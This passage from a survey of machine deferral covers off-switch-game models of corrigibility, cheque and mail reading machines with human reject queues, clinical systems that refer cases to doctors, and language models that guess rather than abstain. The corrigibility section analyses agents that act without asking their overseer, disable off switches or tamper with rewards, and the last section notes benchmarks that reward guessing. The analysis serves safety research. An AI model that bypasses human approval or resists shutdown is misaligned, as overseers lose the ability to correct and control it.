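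If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to ask, since asking is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48. When both are active, the only stable outcome in which neither randomises is that both launch without asking. An agent that waits risks having the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. By launching, it guarantees its own campaign part of the budget.

The agents in this example are only 0.01 from the point where they would stop deferring anyway. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many ways of combining the two values. They proved that it cannot occur when the values are added, because the other agent's contribution then cancels out of the comparison between asking and acting. The values would normally add for a bank with two cheque readers, since one machine's errors do not change the cost of the other's.

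### Deference as a separate objective

So far, the robot has deferred because it expected a better result. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards deference directly. The agent has five objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi sets their weights far enough apart that better performance on the task can never make up for breaking a safety objective. Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, and cause catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as good.

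The first objective gives the agent +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. In a one-round game, the best policy is therefore to wait every time, whatever the agent believes about the action. It will ask even if it is overconfident or has private information. In reject-option terms, its coverage is zero, because a person has to approve every action. The one-round model includes no penalty for using that person's time.

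Always waiting does not ensure a good result either. If p is only 0.5, and g, L and c are as before, asking the human who approves 90 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones is worth −0.65, so a robot that always asks does worse than one that switches itself off. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To guarantee benefit, he borrowed a condition called vigilance from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Vigilance requires the human to stop the agent whenever, given what she knows, she should expect the action to be worse than shutting down.

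One version of the paper, by Nayebi, describes the framework as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The framework's guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than this suggests. The theorem requires the penalty for breaking a safety objective to exceed a bound on all the reward that could come later. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The limit on the probability of failure also grows by a factor of at least about nine with each additional step. Over ten steps, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the errors in the learned objectives are hundreds of millions of times smaller than the safety margins.

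The proof also assumes that any new agent inherits the same five objectives. This assumption lets it meet the requirement that utility indifference failed to meet. An attacker could still overwrite those objectives. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can determine whether an altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

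## Records of working systems: rejected characters, cheques and letters

Models of deference either leave out the cost of a person's time or treat it as known. Organisations that ran reading machines had to find out this cost, because they paid people to deal with everything the machines rejected.

### Sixty million wage reports a quarter

In the 1960s the US Social Security Administration received about 60 million reports of individual workers' earnings every quarter, on forms from 3.4 million employers. Employers completed the forms by hand or with typewriters, bookkeeping machines or computer printers. According to the agency's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*, its search for a machine to read the forms began in 1960, when it wrote to all 33 companies it knew to be working on character recognition. It eventually bought the IBM 1975 Optical Page Reader, which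 started work in August 1966 and is cited in Chow's 1970 paper.

Each line of the form had a Social Security number, a name and an amount of money. The reader scanned the line and sent every character it identified to a computer's memory. If it could not identify one, it sent a placeholder and stored the position of the line. At the bottom of the page, it marked every line that contained a placeholder, ejected the sheet and wrote the results to magnetic tape. Operators later punched the marked lines by hand, according to Gronmeyer, Ruffin and colleagues (1978), in *An Overview of Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Technology and Techniques*, a survey for the US Defense Mapping Agency.

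Rabinow's reader had stopped the paper and waited for a clerk. This would have been impractical for the IBM 1975, which read about 64,000 lines an hour and rejected nearly half of them, so it would have had to stop about eight times a second. Other offices wanted both options. Maryland's income tax division, for example, asked suppliers for a reader that could either halt while an operator keyed the missing character at a screen or run continuously and drop rejected documents into a separate receiver.

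Gronmeyer and colleagues report that the IBM 1975 accepted 52 to 55 per cent of lines. It stopped processing a page once it had rejected half the lines, to avoid wasting time on bad copy. Its rate of substitutions (reading one character as another) was about 4 per cent.

The acceptance rate of 55 per cent is low because it counts lines, and one unread character was enough to reject a line. If a line has 30 characters and the machine can identify each with a probability of 98 per cent, independently of the others, it will read only 55 per cent of lines without a placeholder. The same machine could be advertised as rejecting 2 per cent of characters or 45 per cent of lines.

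The substitution rate is harder to interpret because Gronmeyer and colleagues do not state whether it refers to characters or lines. On the more favourable interpretation, 4 per cent of lines had a single wrong character, which means the Social Security reader misread about one character in 750. Rabinow, whom they also interviewed, put the standard commercial error rate for machine print at one character in 100,000, but most commercial readers probably had easier material than forms from millions of different offices.

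In 1972 the agency asked for a better machine and required it to accept at least 65 per cent of lines. The reader it bought, the Input 80 from Recognition Equipment, accepted 68 per cent, again with a substitution rate of 4 per cent. It put a red dot on each line it could not read, and staff processed those lines by hand and merged them with the rest. They also processed 1 per cent of the data by hand as a quality check, which can reveal mistakes in lines the machine has accepted.

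### People for the reject queue

Buyers were calculating how many rejects they could afford before the IBM 1975 existed. *Automatic Character Recognition*, a 1961 survey from the National Bureau of Standards, did this calculation for offices that paid keypunch operators $4,000 a year. It spread the price of a reader over five years and assumed that the office would keep enough operators to key the rejected documents.

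The calculation fits in a line. If N operators earn s dollars a year each, and a reader that costs P dollars rejects a share R of the documents, the office pays P/5 for the machine and RNs for the remaining operators. It breaks even when this equals the old wage bill, Ns, which gives

R = 1 − P/(5Ns).

An office with ten operators and a $100,000 reader breaks even at a reject rate of 50 per cent, and one with fifty operators and a $300,000 reader breaks even at 70 per cent. The Bureau suggested halving such figures for safety, and still thought the larger office would save money if the machine rejected 35 per cent of its documents. A machine with a high reject rate could therefore be a sound purchase, provided the buyer had budgeted for people to process the rejected documents.

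This formula has no term for misreadings. The Bureau reasoned that a buyer who accepted a high reject rate might hold misreadings to a negligible level, leaving only the rejects to price. This is closer to selective classification than to Chow's rule. But the Social Security figures suggest that "negligible" was optimistic for difficult material, since substitutions remained even after nearly half the lines went to operators.

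The cost of handling one reject can be estimated from the agency's accounts. The Social Security Administration saved about $12,000 per million items, or 1.2 cents each, when employers sent their reports on magnetic tape and nobody had to punch and verify cards. In the late 1960s its optical reader was transferring about 18 million items a quarter to tape. If it was already accepting 52 to 55 per cent of lines, it must have been rejecting roughly another 15 million, which would have cost about $180,000 a quarter to key. At the Bureau's assumed speed of three characters a second, and with 30 characters to a line, keying them would have taken about 80 full-time operators, not counting verification. These are rough numbers from different years, but they indicate the scale of the manual work that one machine still required.

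The Social Security Administration continued to have staff key the reports that scanners could not read, at centres in Pennsylvania, New Mexico and California, according to its 1985 history *Early Operations*. After Congress replaced most quarterly reports with annual ones, the whole year's paper reports arrived within three months, and the agency hired seasonal workers to process them.

### Two rates and the customer's limit

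Engineers in this field commonly gave the error rate and the reject rate together. Casey and Nagy (1966), who worked on recognising Chinese characters at IBM, reported an error rate of 1 per cent and a reject rate of 7 per cent on characters they had not used in designing the system.

Customers wrote both rates into their tenders. For annual wage forms, the Social Security Administration asked for a machine that would accept at least 96 per cent of digits and 93 per cent of letters, with substitutions of at most 0.75 per cent for digits and 3 per cent for letters. The manufacturer had to find thresholds that met these limits. The substitution limit may have been stricter for digits because a wrong digit can change an account number or a sum of money, whereas a misspelt name is often still recognisable, or digits may have been easier to read.

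*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes a neural-network system for reading the amount on a cheque. A bank had told the researchers that such a system would be worth buying if it read half the cheques with less than 1 per cent error and left the other half to human operators. The paper gives this target as 50 per cent correct, 49 per cent rejected and 1 per cent wrong. The bank would therefore tolerate about one wrong amount in every 51 cheques that the machine accepted.

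The system first finds the places on the cheque where the amount might be, then cuts each into pieces of ink and scores the possible characters. It adds up penalties for each way of reading the pieces as a valid amount, and chooses the reading with the lowest total. Totals from different cheques are not on the same scale, so to decide whether to reject a cheque, the system compares the best reading with all the alternatives for that cheque. This gives an estimate of the probability that the best reading is right, and the system rejects the cheque if the estimate is below a threshold, much as Chow's rule does. The network that reads single characters also has a "rubbish" class for badly formed characters and unknown symbols, so part of the system deals with novelty.

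On 646 business cheques with machine-printed amounts, the results were as follows:

| System | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's minimum for economic use | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% |

All three rows have the same error rate, so the improvement is entirely in the number of rejects. For every million cheques of this kind, operators would handle 170,000 instead of 310,000. A better recogniser could have been used to reduce errors while keeping the operators' workload the same, but the bank had already said what error rate it would accept, and the remaining expense was staff.

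But the test was small for a claim about errors. One per cent of 646 cheques is six or seven, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2 per cent. LeCun and his co-authors add that systems integrators found the system better than its commercial rivals in an independent test in 1995, and that several US banks had used it since June 1996 to read millions of cheques a day. They give no error or reject rates from the banks.

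In 1961 the National Bureau of Standards found performance data on working systems "largely lacking" and had almost no customer experience to report outside one manufacturer's installations. One of those installations, a reader at the Atlantic City Electric Company, reportedly did the work of eight operators in a twentieth of the time, with 2 per cent rejects and no errors discovered so far. The rejects were easy to count, but errors could have gone unnoticed. Sixteen years later, Agrawala complained in the preface to *Machine Recognition of Patterns* that published accounts of commercial systems often left out crucial details for proprietary reasons. He considered character recognition the best-documented application in the field, so the records of other machines must have been even thinner.

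Agrawala also thought that the early work on character recognition had ignored theoretical advances and relied on ad hoc techniques. If he was right, a reading machine's reject threshold is weak evidence that its designers had applied Chow's rule. They may have adjusted the threshold until the customer was satisfied. Later researchers automated the adjustment. The slides on *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe a method in which the user assigns values to errors, rejects and correct answers, and the computer searches for the threshold that gives the best overall result.

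### The rise and fall of the remote encoding centres

The largest reject queue covered here belonged to the US Postal Service. When a sorting machine could not read an address, it sent an image of the envelope to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer viewed it and entered the information needed to sort the letter. The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994 and was expected to last ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). Within three years there were 55 centres, and in 1997 their staff processed 19 billion images. The centres employed about 32,000 keyers at one time, according to NALC, the letter carriers' union.

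Salt Lake City has been the only centre since 2014. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that the centre has more than 730 staff and handles about 2.3 million images a day. The machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and about 99 per cent by 2024.

The number of images in the queue depends on the volume of mail as well as on the share that the machines cannot read, so the closures do not directly measure the reject rate. USPS attributes the decline partly to people sending fewer handwritten letters. Those letters were harder for the machines to read, so the reject rate would have fallen somewhat even if the machines had not improved.

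The published figures do not fit together very well either. Nineteen billion images a year is about 52 million a day, so the queue has shrunk to about one twenty-third of its former size. If the unreadable share fell from more than half to 1 per cent, the queue should have shrunk to less than a fiftieth, even with no fall in the volume of mail. Some of the difference may come from packages or from change-of-address mail, which the Salt Lake City centre took over from centres that closed. According to a CBS News report, reprinted in Postal Times' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting*, about 75,000 of the 3 million letters a day at the Salt Lake City sorting plant, or 2.5 per cent, go to keyers. I would trust the direction of this enormous change more than any of the percentages.

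The Postal Service had planned for the work to disappear. WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, reported on the closure of a centre that had opened as a temporary site in 1994. Officials attributed the closure to machines that could by then read virtually all addresses. They did not count the workers they were laying off as full-time employees, because the site was never meant to be permanent. Yet the centre with a ten-year life expectancy was still running around the clock thirty years after it opened. Addresses that need a human reader can be a very small share of the mail and still provide work for hundreds of people.

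Closing the other centres also removed the capacity to handle a rise in unreadable mail. If a change in envelopes or printing raised the unreadable share from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the queue would grow to about 11.5 million images a day, and the Postal Service would need more than 3,600 people at the present output per employee. It could hire them or let the mail wait. An organisation that supervises AI agents might face the same problem with less time to respond. A long period with few questions from the agents is a good reason to cut the staff who answer them, and a sudden run of questions probably means that something unfamiliar has happened.

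### Mistakes that somebody could put right

A bank that tolerates one wrong amount in every hundred cheques would have 10,000 wrong amounts daily if it processed a million cheques a day. It can reasonably accept these errors because the misread cheques still exist, usually with the amount written in both figures and words, so somebody can find the mistake and correct the account. The Social Security Administration likewise ran balancing and reconciliation checks on its wage data. A letter sorted to the wrong town can be forwarded to the right one.

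The same error rate would be ruinous for an agent in Plaut and colleagues' model, because the agent has to get through every step without a catastrophe. A bank could not have learned this from the records of its cheque readers, since a misread cheque does not stop it from reading the next one. The thresholds used in these systems do not carry over to AI agents, but the practices do: reporting both the error rate and the reject rate, putting a price on each handover, paying for the people who take over, and letting whoever bears the loss choose the threshold.

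These records also contain surprisingly little about the people who handled the rejects. The National Bureau of Standards warned that human copying errors were erratic and hard to find without checking everything, whereas a machine tended to repeat the same confusions, such as an O for a Q. Operators transposed characters, skipped lines and lost concentration. But the account of the Social Security readers by Gronmeyer and colleagues gives a substitution rate for each machine and none for the operators who punched the rejected lines. The agency knew how often its machines rejected a line, but the account doesn't indicate that anyone measured how often the operators then entered it correctly.

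## Clinical studies: machines that refer uncertain cases to doctors

Banks and post offices counted the items their machines rejected but left little record of how well clerks handled them. Medical researchers can often check both the machine and the doctor against a biopsy or a later diagnosis. They usually report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

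In retrospective simulations, researchers replay old cases and assume that a doctor who received a referral would have given the opinion on record, whereas in trials they observe doctors working with the machine.

### Smears that nobody reads

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. A specialist called a cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. In September 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath, for rechecking slides that people had already read. NeoPath then asked to use it on slides that no one had read yet. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an advisory panel opposed this in 1996 and called for more prospective studies, which follow new cases as they arrive.

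The FDA's May 1998 approval, recorded in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed AutoPap to classify up to 25 per cent of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. AutoPap also had to select at least 15 per cent for a second manual reading. The approval did not cover slides that a laboratory had designated "high risk".

AutoPap had a reject option, but the only answer it could give by itself was to clear a slide. It could not diagnose an abnormality, so every suspicious slide went to a person. Under Chow's 1957 theory, this can be the right design. If a wrong "abnormal" is bad enough and a second look takes little enough effort, the machine should never answer "abnormal" by itself.

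The supporting study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes the design. A cytotechnologist first read each slide, and the laboratory rechecked a random 10 per cent, as in routine practice. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The laboratories filed roughly the lowest-ranked quarter as normal, and cytotechnologists read the rest with AutoPap's ranking score beside each slide. They reread the highest-ranked slides, about 15 per cent. With this arrangement, the laboratories found more abnormal slides than with routine practice, and specificity was also better.

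The improvement probably came from rechecking the most suspicious slides instead of a random sample, or from people looking harder at slides with a high score, since leaving a quarter of the slides unread cannot in itself reveal more abnormalities. The study does not separate these two effects. It also investigated only the slides on which the two methods disagreed, so any abnormality that both missed would have gone undetected.

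A much larger British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), later tested AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, and a rival system. It included samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. For 48,271 of them, the laboratory read the sample both manually and with a machine's help, and doctors acted on the worse result. People therefore read the slides that FocalPoint would have filed unread.

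FocalPoint marked 22 per cent of slides for no further review. Those slides held only 3.1 per cent of the detected cases of CIN2+ (precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer). Kitchener and colleagues calculated that the option would miss less than 1 per cent of cases if laboratories used it only for routine screening samples. That supports the FDA's decision not to let laboratories use the machine on "high risk" slides.

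Referring slides to people worked less well. For the remaining slides, the machines selected the areas that looked most abnormal and showed them to a reader on an automated microscope. Readers got through 60 to 80 per cent more slides a day, but machine-assisted reading was 8 per cent less sensitive to CIN2+ than manual reading. In most missed cases, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells, but the reader had not recognised them. Readers also found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing assisted reading but considered "no further review" reliable enough to save staff time.

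### Measuring a network's doubt

AutoPap ranked slides by how abnormal they looked. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ranked photographs of the back of the eye by a neural network's uncertainty about whether they showed diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness.

Their method relies on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Leibig and colleagues left it on and passed each photograph through the network 100 times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the 100 outputs was the network's estimate of the probability of disease, and their standard deviation measured its uncertainty. If the outputs all lie close to 0.95, the network classifies the photograph itself,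 but if they range from 0.3 to 0.95, it refers the photograph to a doctor.

They tested this on 53,576 photographs the network had not seen in training. When the network had to detect even mild disease, it was right about 87 per cent of the time. After it referred the most uncertain 20 per cent, it was right on at least 90 per cent of the rest. Out of every 100 photographs, it would misread 13 if it kept them all and at most 8 if it referred 20. Those 20 would include about 5 it would have misread and 15 it would have read correctly. Referring 20 at random would remove only two or three errors.

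Leibig and colleagues also tried the network's ordinary output, with dropout off, and referred the photographs for which it was closest to 0.5. This is Chow's rule for two classes, with the raw output used as the posterior probability. For mild disease, it did worse than random referral until the share referred reached about 30 per cent. But the same rule worked about as well as the standard deviation when applied to the average of the 100 outputs. It had done badly at first because the network's ordinary probabilities were poorly calibrated, and averaging improved them.

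The uncertainty measure was less useful for detecting unfamiliar kinds of images. Leibig and colleagues gave the network 49,101 ordinary colour photographs unrelated to eyes. Its uncertainty was higher for these on average, but it was also high for many retinal images, so the two groups overlapped. A separate model that measured how much an image's features differed from those of the training images distinguished the two groups more clearly.

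This study scored only the photographs the network kept, and no doctor read the ones it referred. If doctors misread a quarter of the referred photographs, the total number of errors would be the same as with no referral. Such an error rate is plausible because the network tended to refer ambiguous cases. At one setting, nearly 20 per cent of the referred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8 per cent of those it kept.

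Leibig and colleagues present referral as imitating a junior doctor who consults a more experienced colleague. They cite neither reject-option research nor AI safety research.

### The case for "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that medical models in general should be able to return "I don't know", so that somebody can seek another opinion or order another test. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not abstain.

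Kompa and colleagues distinguish a probability near one half from a probability that is itself unreliable. They trained a model of heart disease on 1,000 random resamples of the same data and compared its predictions for two patients. The first patient's estimated risk was 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the second's was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. They would flag the second patient as needing more information. Chow's rule, with equal penalties for both kinds of error, would refer the first patient sooner, because 55 per cent is closer to 50 per cent. KWIK learners differ from Chow's rule in much the same way.

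Kompa and colleagues suggest that when the model abstains, the doctor might still see its estimate, with a warning attached. This gives the doctor more information but makes the doctor's second opinion less independent.

Their article makes an argument and surveys methods, but it offers no trial evidence that patients do better when a model abstains. It cites both of Chow's papers, Geifman and El-Yaniv, and Mozannar and Sontag, but no AI safety research. Five years later, *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* repeated the demand and reported that most current models still could not meet it.

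### CoDoC: choosing between the model and the clinician

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) introduced CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a system that weighs the clinician's accuracy against the model's, as in learning to defer. It works with diagnostic models that a hospital cannot alter, often for regulatory or commercial reasons. CoDoC uses the model's confidence score, not the image itself, to decide whether to accept the model's answer or send the image to clinicians to read as usual, without AI.

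To train CoDoC, a hospital needs a set of past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC uses these to estimate how sensitivity and specificity would change if clinicians took over all the cases with a particular score.

For example, a model might classify every score above 0.5 as cancer. Among past cases, 2 per cent of the women with cancer and 2 per cent of the healthy women scored around 0.6. Clinicians missed a fifth of those cancers and cleared three-quarters of those healthy women. If clinicians decided these cases instead of the model, sensitivity would fall by 0.4 percentage points and specificity would rise by 1.5. A hospital that weights sensitivity and specificity equally should therefore refer the cases to clinicians. If it gives sensitivity nine times the weight, it should leave them to the model, because the loss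 then counts as 3.6 and the gain as 1.5.

Past data often contain few cancers, so the estimates for neighbouring scores can differ by chance. CoDoC smooths these estimates, whereas an earlier mammography study by Leibig and colleagues searched directly for the best cut-off scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large data sets, but CoDoC did better when it had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

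The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with a different diagnostic model on 7,074 examinations from New York, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The table shows the settings they chose to reduce false alarms.

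| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| England: CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| England: CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| New York: one reader | 96.7% | 84.5% | 1 |
| New York: CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 96.7% | 90.9% | 0.47 |

In England, deferring to double reading cut the readers' workload by two-thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20 per cent, from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent of healthy women. At other settings, CoDoC found more cancers instead, raising sensitivity to 71.0 per cent with a specificity of 95.1 per cent.

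The version that defers to one reader needs more caution. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers at the setting in the table. Their statistical tests counted a result as no worse if it was within 5 percentage points of the comparison, which for sensitivity would allow about 21 more missed cancers in the English data. The New York test set contained only about 30 cancers, so its sensitivity figures could easily have come out several points higher or lower.

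Deferral did not always help. In Dhaka, researchers had collected chest X-rays from 23,954 people to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while requiring a human reading for roughly one in every three or four people. It did not improve the two strongest systems, which were already much better than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, but those two systems barely improved. Their confidence scores contained no useful information about when a radiologist would do better, though a method that examined the X-rays might still find some.

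Moving a model to a new hospital raises the same problem as changing the printers at a bank. Dvijotham and colleagues tested the diagnostic model from the English study at an American screening centre whose cases it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. After retraining on local cases, CoDoC reduced the number of women recalled for further tests from 127 to 96 per thousand while detecting cancers at the same rate as a single reader. It also more than halved the number of readings. Retraining on only 40 local cases still gave some improvement. In England, CoDoC had no information about age but deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model was less accurate than the readers.

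Other retrospective studies also report large reductions in the number of cases doctors need to review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36 per cent of patients, compared with 69 per cent for the older method at the same accuracy score. A system for grading liver scarring in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reduced the need for a radiologist by 74 to 92 per cent. The radiologists in that study were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, so there was a benefit to dividing the work between them.

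Dvijotham and colleagues credit Chow with originating selective prediction and cite Mozannar and Sontag on deferral. Their review of related work does not mention AI safety research. The reject-option paper *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) in turn cites CoDoC and several studies of mammography triage, alongside Geifman and El-Yaniv.

### What old opinions cannot show

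The English readers in the CoDoC study had given their opinions years before CoDoC existed, during routine work in which nearly all the women were healthy. A doctor who read only the mammograms CoDoC referred would see a higher proportion of cancers. If 1,000 mammograms include 16 cancers, and a machine refers 150 mammograms that include 8 of them, the proportion the doctor sees rises from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 19. The doctor might become more alert, might tire more quickly without easy cases, or might treat the referral itself as a sign of cancer. Any of these would make the doctor's accuracy differ from what CoDoC had learned from the records.

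Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed independent readings and that only prospective studies can measure how clinicians and AI affect each other. Google DeepMind (2023) called the setting "hypothetical" in its summary of the work.

Old opinions do show how often the machine and the doctor fail on the same case. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. A simulation that assumed independent errors would therefore overestimate the benefit of referral, but CoDoC's records already include the overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that hospitals audit these shared errors, because the reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require it.

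### MASAI: radiologists at work with AI

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) observed how radiologists worked when they could see a machine's assessment. Women in the control group had standard double reading. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

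This machine has zero coverage by the definitions used for cheque readers, because a radiologist reads every mammogram. It only selects which mammograms get a second reading. It selects them by risk, not uncertainty, so an almost certain cancer gets two readers, just as a doubtful one might. MASAI's rule is therefore closer to the AutoPap rule that sent the most suspicious slides for a recheck than to Chow's rule.

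*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. They are screening's closest equivalent to a misread cheque that nobody notices until later. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

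| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The true effect could be a fall of a third, no change or a modest increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

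The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on whether the extra cancers needed treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers it likely that they did, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

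MASAI tested the triage and the marks on the images together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated them by hiding the AI results from the radiologists. The AI acted as an independent third reader, and a high enough score sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this also worked better than conventional reading. A machine can therefore improve screening without changing how radiologists first judge a mammogram, although ScreenTrustCAD added a reader where MASAI removed one from most cases.

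Software updates make the results harder to apply. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared MASAI's version of the software with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Both gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of these to a single reader.

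### How clinicians respond to a machine's doubt

Clinicians say they want to know when a model is unsure. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, 22 of 23 health professionals who tried a decision aid for COVID-19 at least slightly agreed that the uncertainty behind a recommendation mattered to them. They rated it above an explanation of how the model worked mathematically. The group was small, and wanting this information does not show that clinicians use it well.

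*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* presents ConfiDx, a language model trained to give a diagnosis and to indicate when the evidence is insufficient. In a test on 200 hospital cases, experts who had its help were 10.7 per cent better at recognising uncertain cases and 26.3 per cent better at explaining the uncertainty. Their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate.

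The experts had misdiagnosed 38 of the 200 cases, and ConfiDx disagreed with them on 28 of those. It also disagreed with 14 of their 162 correct diagnoses, so the expert was wrong in two out of three disagreements. However, a disagreement does not supply the right diagnosis, and ConfiDx alone was less accurate than the experts. An expert who learns that a case is doubtful may have no better answer to give, unless the warning leads to another test or a colleague's opinion.

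Doctors can also wait for more information. *DoC* (2026) studies a model that receives an emergency crew's conversation in parts and decides after each one whether to commit to a diagnosis or "defer", which here means waiting for more of the conversation, not passing the case to someone else. A clinician with emergency medical certification read 60 transcripts in the same parts and also chose after each one whether to commit or wait.

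On average, the clinician committed after 19 per cent of the conversation and the model after 22 per cent. When they committed, the clinician was right in 68.3 per cent of cases and the model in 75.0 per cent. After 30 per cent of the conversation, the model was right on 42 of the 60 cases and the clinician on 37, but by the end the clinician was ahead, with 54 correct to the model's 48. Two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, also did better than the clinician early on. One person's results on 60 cases are weak evidence about clinicians in general, but they suggest that the better choice between machine and human can change during a case, whereas CoDoC makes that choice once, from a single score.

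## Experiments on language models and agents that should abstain or ask

A language model can abstain without the kind of referral rule that designers added to the image classifiers in the clinical studies, because it can already write "I don't know." Whether it does so at the right time depends on its training and instructions. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

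The experiments below use questions with no definite answer, and legitimate tasks that an agent should not complete as given. They do not cover refusals of harmful requests, which a model may be able to answer correctly.

### Why a model guesses

Language models invent answers partly because of pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to invent an answer for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

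Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so they reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they tend to choose models that guess.

Their remedy is the scoring rule that Jiang matched to Chow's. Each question includes a confidence target t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right scores (p − t)/(1 − t) points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above t. This is Chow's threshold with d = 1 − t.

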